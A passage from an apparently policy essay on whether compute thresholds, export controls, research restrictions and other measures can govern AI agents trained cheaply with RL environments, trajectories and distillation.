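RL rollouts are the hardest case to classify. A developer can't do RL without them, so the natural reading is that they count as part of it, except perhaps when customers produced them during ordinary work. Aguirre's rule would include even those rollouts if they shaped the new version.

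His rule also has a gap, because the tracing stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material. If a programmer rewrites much of an agent's patch and a developer then trains on the result, the developer might no longer have to count the agent's training, even though the patch still depends on it. A company could pay people to edit a teacher's trajectories to avoid counting the teacher's training.

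### The case against a plain sum

In 2025, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team argued that the sum of pre-training and post-training compute is becoming a worse estimate of what a model can do. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and increasing it reliably produced better models. Since then, developers have found uses of compute that bring much larger gains per operation.

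The main example is o1. Its reasoning training added little to total training compute, but together with longer reasoning it raised the score on a set of hard mathematics problems from GPT-4o's 50% to 95%. This comparison rests on estimates, because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o or said how much compute the reasoning training used. In a second example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

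A regulator couldn't fix this by multiplying every RL operation by a fixed number, because the same RL that greatly improves a strong base model may do nothing for a weak one, as Verma found with a 14-billion-parameter model that failed to learn bug repair. Epoch AI notes that the quality of the reward model may also matter, and that researchers know little about how these factors combine. It also thinks that lowering the threshold every year wouldn't be enough, because the methods keep changing.

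Training compute can be a poor measure of a distilled model's capabilities, whether or not the total includes the compute used to train its teacher, the model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% as much compute to train. A regulator who counts only DistilBERT's own training would find it trivial, while adding the teacher's training brings the total to 103% of the teacher's compute and ranks DistilBERT above its more capable teacher.

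Epoch AI still considers compute useful as a first filter. Like Heim and Koessler, it argues that developers can estimate compute in advance and auditors can check it afterwards. It adds that the figures are comparable between companies, and that the developers who spend the most on compute will probably keep producing the most capable models. These reasons, too, support a threshold better than a cap.

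### How far better counting would help

Counting the compute used to generate training data would be easy, but it would hardly affect small agents. Adding the teacher's attempts would bring the 32-billion-parameter OpenSWE model to about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP and the RepoFactory model to about 2.7 × 10^21, both still below the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues require approval.

Counting the training of base models and teachers makes a much bigger difference, multiplying SERA's total by nearly 8,000. If that training counted, nobody could legally train on GLM-4.6's output under a cap of 10^24, so a developer could no longer get around the cap by copying a stronger model. Ansari cites four known ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, expanding one, or letting a model use more compute when it answers. Counting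 inherited compute would deal with the first three.

But such a rule would be hard to apply. One trajectory from GLM-4.6 would add as much to the count as a million would, and text from the internet now includes the output of many models. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, so that an inspector could add up all the computation behind a model's parameters. Nobody makes such chips yet, and models and datasets already in circulation have no receipts.

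Even a perfect count of computation would leave out the work people put into tasks and graders, and most of the gain from choosing tasks at the right pass rate. A count of training computation also leaves out what an agent gains from better tools or from notes it keeps between jobs.

Regulators could respond to such gains by lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of tests and lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This would account for better tasks without measuring their quality. But regulators would learn of each improvement only after someone had trained the model, and a lower limit would not recall a model whose parameters were already public. Scher and colleagues worry about the same delay. They say a sudden advance in the use of fine-tuning could seriously endanger their agreement with little warning, which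 is one reason their draft restricts research as well as computation.

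## Whether environments and trajectories can be regulated directly

A government could try to control the tasks, graders and trajectories instead of waiting for such an advance. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute suits regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. These materials have some of those properties while a company is selling them, but almost none once someone has published them.

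### How training material compares with chips

A large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of power, whereas training material consists of files. At four characters per token, LIMI's 78 trajectories take up about 13 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs. Environments are larger because they include codebases and containers, but they run mostly on ordinary servers. Outsiders can detect the trade in this material through contracts, payments and the hiring of experts, but they have much less evidence when a laboratory builds the material itself or downloads it.

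A government can deny a buyer compute by blocking a sale of chips. But selling another copy of an environment costs almost nothing, as ChinaTalk points out, and the seller keeps the original. Sellers can still refuse customers while the material is private, and laboratories pay a large premium for exclusive use, so they evidently expect such refusals to work for a while. But nobody can withdraw tasks that have already been published, such as OpenSWE's.

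Measurement is a harder problem because training material, unlike compute, has no agreed unit. FLOP mean the same thing in every laboratory, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that existing rules rely on figures developers report themselves. Some environments hold hundreds of tasks and others only one, so a limit on the number of environments would treat similar collections very differently.

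Counting tasks or trajectories would be more consistent but would be a poor guide to capability, since training on LIMI's 78 trajectories raised a model's AgencyBench score far more than training on 10,000 coding examples. How useful a task is also depends on the model being trained. A licensing authority would therefore have to train models on the material to find out how useful it was, or trust the seller's description.

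The supply chain for chips is extremely narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the lithography machines required for the most advanced chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. The market for training material also looks concentrated. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. But market shares exclude free collections and everything laboratories build for themselves. Newcomers can also enter cheaply, as Fu and colleagues did with OpenSWE.

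### The same tasks for testing and training

Any licence would also affect people who test models for danger, because they need the same tasks as people who train models. To test whether an agent can break into a computer network, an evaluator puts it in a simulated network, tells it to break in and has a grader check the result. A developer who uses the same task for RL gets an agent that is better at breaking in. The evaluator's records of successful attempts could also serve as examples for fine-tuning.

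A licence could allow people to keep such tasks for testing but forbid training on them. Since the files are the same in both cases, an inspector would have to examine the training run to check compliance. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for this for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Before such a run, the developer must disclose all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve the run in writing. They could refuse it because of the tasks it used. Training agents like SERA takes less compute than that and needs no approval, so inspectors could not enforce the licence there.

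A ban on possessing the tasks would avoid that problem but would stop independent evaluators from working. A government could exempt an official testing institute and keep the most dangerous tasks there. This would also make test results more reliable by keeping the tasks out of training data, but outside researchers could no longer check the results.

### Where controls could work

Commercial sales are the easiest part to regulate. Dagher points out that data companies serve a few well-known customers, so they could check who their buyers are far more easily than an AI company could check its millions of users.

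The best material also takes a lot of skilled labour. Mercor had 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, each spend five to ten days on one set of simulated firms. That is roughly five to ten years of work for one person. With so many people involved, a company that broke the rules would run a high risk of exposure. American law already provides bounties of 10 to 30% for people who report violations of the emergency powers that Dagher wants to use.

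Regulators could also target environments that teach dangerous subjects. ChinaTalk warns that biology environments could make models better at gene synthesis and at designing biological weapons. Xi and colleagues found that training a model in one environment did little to improve its performance in most others. If that also holds for larger models, a developer who can't get tasks in a dangerous field will have trouble teaching a model the skill by other means.

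Offensive hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work, because an agent that practises repairing security flaws also learns to recognise them. ChinaTalk counts coding environments among those that help a model find weaknesses to exploit. A definition broad enough to cover them would require a licence for much of the world's practice material for programming, while a narrower one would leave them unregulated. Biology overlaps with drug research in a similar way, but it probably has no public stock of ready-made tasks like GitHub's pull requests, so controls could achieve more there.

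Privacy law already covers some of the data that developers collect from users, so a regulator can act against a company that trains on personal data without a legal basis. But these laws protect the people whose data is used and don't limit what a model may learn. If users agree, a company can train on as many of their sessions as it likes.

### Proposals to restrict sales and exports

Dagher's proposal is the most specific and names RL environments. He starts from the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which bars or restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China and other listed countries. The program excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, so it doesn't cover most training material.

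He wants the president to declare the supply of AI development services to these countries a national emergency, and he wants the department to write a new rule prohibiting sales to listed Chinese developers. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to establish who owns the customer and what it plans to train. The rule would cover only material that a vendor makes to a customer's specifications. Public environments and datasets would stay legal, partly because American law protects publication.

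This could raise costs for Chinese laboratories, although they could still download OpenSWE and build more tasks themselves. It would not limit agents in general, because American laboratories could buy as much as before.

Other responses to the sales are less detailed. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy wants targeted restrictions on selling training data and closer scrutiny of federal contractors with Chinese customers, Townhall reports. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, warned that data companies must stop working for China if they want government contracts, according to *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. That condition would be easy to enforce because the government chooses its own contractors, and Surge AI has worked for the Air Force and the Army. Global Times replied that such pressure would fracture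 the industry and make everyone pay more.

Washington's other recent measures concern hardware. In November 2026, the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

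China's draft rules go further on data. On 16 October 2026, China proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies, including training data and agents, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporters must already register such transfers while the ministries consider comments on the draft. Open-source technology and public research would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Like Dagher's rule, the Chinese draft restricts exports but not domestic use of the same material.

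### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere, so Article VIII of their draft restricts research as well as trade. It covers improvements to training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to build them. An international body would sort the restricted research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. In an emergency, the body's director could change these categories immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

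The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes data curation, data generation and RL algorithms, but doesn't mention environments or graders. It would probably cover a new way of producing them, but it is much less clear whether it would cover additional tasks made by a known method. SERA's technique for making trajectories without tests might count as restricted research, because it greatly reduced the chip time needed to train a coding agent. But a company that used the published technique to make another 100,000 trajectories would arguably not be doing research.

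Article VIII also permits and encourages research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities. A developer could call software repair a specific application, and regulators would then have to judge how far the skill transfers to other tasks. The experiments on transfer give them little basis for a confident judgment.

The drafters admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think inspectors could enforce the restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate is too low for environments. Dagher says the leading data companies each employ tens of thousands of contractors, including lawyers, bankers and consultants. Restricting their work would mean regulating many people who have never trained a model.

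### Enforcement as the compute required falls

If governments don't regulate training material, the compute needed for a given capability will keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year as training methods improve. If that continued, training a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could do that in about a week.

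Koopmanschap and Barten examine how such a fall would affect enforcement. They divide enforcement into preventing violations at monitored facilities, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing facilities. For each task, they look for the level of compute below which enforcement stops working.

Monitoring declared facilities stays feasible because inspectors can watch each chip and, if necessary, cut the power to a whole site. Monitoring gets more expensive as smaller sites become important. Tracking new chips also stays feasible while so few companies can make them, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

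Searches for undeclared facilities fail first, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and inspectors have more buildings to consider. If governments track all new chips, they need to search only for those that existed when the agreement began, so starting early leaves fewer chips to find. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips. Enforcement would be harder still if consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors could also train dangerous systems.

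Chips that count their own operations would help inspectors, but they may come too late. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would have fallen more than 400-fold by then.

### Other ways to limit agents

Governments that can't control training material directly have four main alternatives.

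| Option | Main cost | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute caps | Blocks more useful training and requires many more inspections | New base models and large RL runs | Existing models and cheap fine-tuning |
| Capability evaluations | Experts must keep building new tests | Improvements from any source, including better tasks | Models that nobody submits, and later changes |
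| Duties on deployment | Companies must monitor users, which raises privacy problems | Hosted agents, including their tools and notes | Models that people run themselves |
| Control of base-model release | Less open research and competition | Further training by outsiders | Published models and the developer's own post-training |

The cap would have to be much lower to stop agents that take little compute to train. On 16 chips, the whole SERA project would take two and a half days. To enforce a limit at that scale, inspectors would have to find the kind of small facility that Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to miss.

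Evaluations measure capability directly, so they can detect gains that a FLOP count would miss. They also take little compute. If a model with 32 billion active parameters attempts 500 tasks ten times each, at 100,000 tokens per attempt, the total is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the draft agreement's cap on training. But the result applies only to the version tested, so evaluators would have to try low-compute fine-tuning like SERA's before they could call a published model safe.

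The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if the developers agree. In the United States, members of both parties support bills that would require developers of the most advanced models to adopt a framework for managing risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Duties on deployment could take effect soonest. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring or restricting models in use already have a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a state that runs its own models, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model.

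Controlling the release of models would do the most to limit low-compute post-training, because the small coding agents all started from published models. Governments can act quickly when a company hosts the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within days of its launch, after the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). Anthropic shut it down globally because it couldn't immediately verify where its users were, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. The government later eased the restrictions.

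Governments have been reluctant to restrict open release. The American AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. China's draft would require licences to export the core technology of models that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. Qwen3-32B, the base model for SERA, has about a sixtieth of the parameters needed to meet the draft's size threshold, and its weights are already public.
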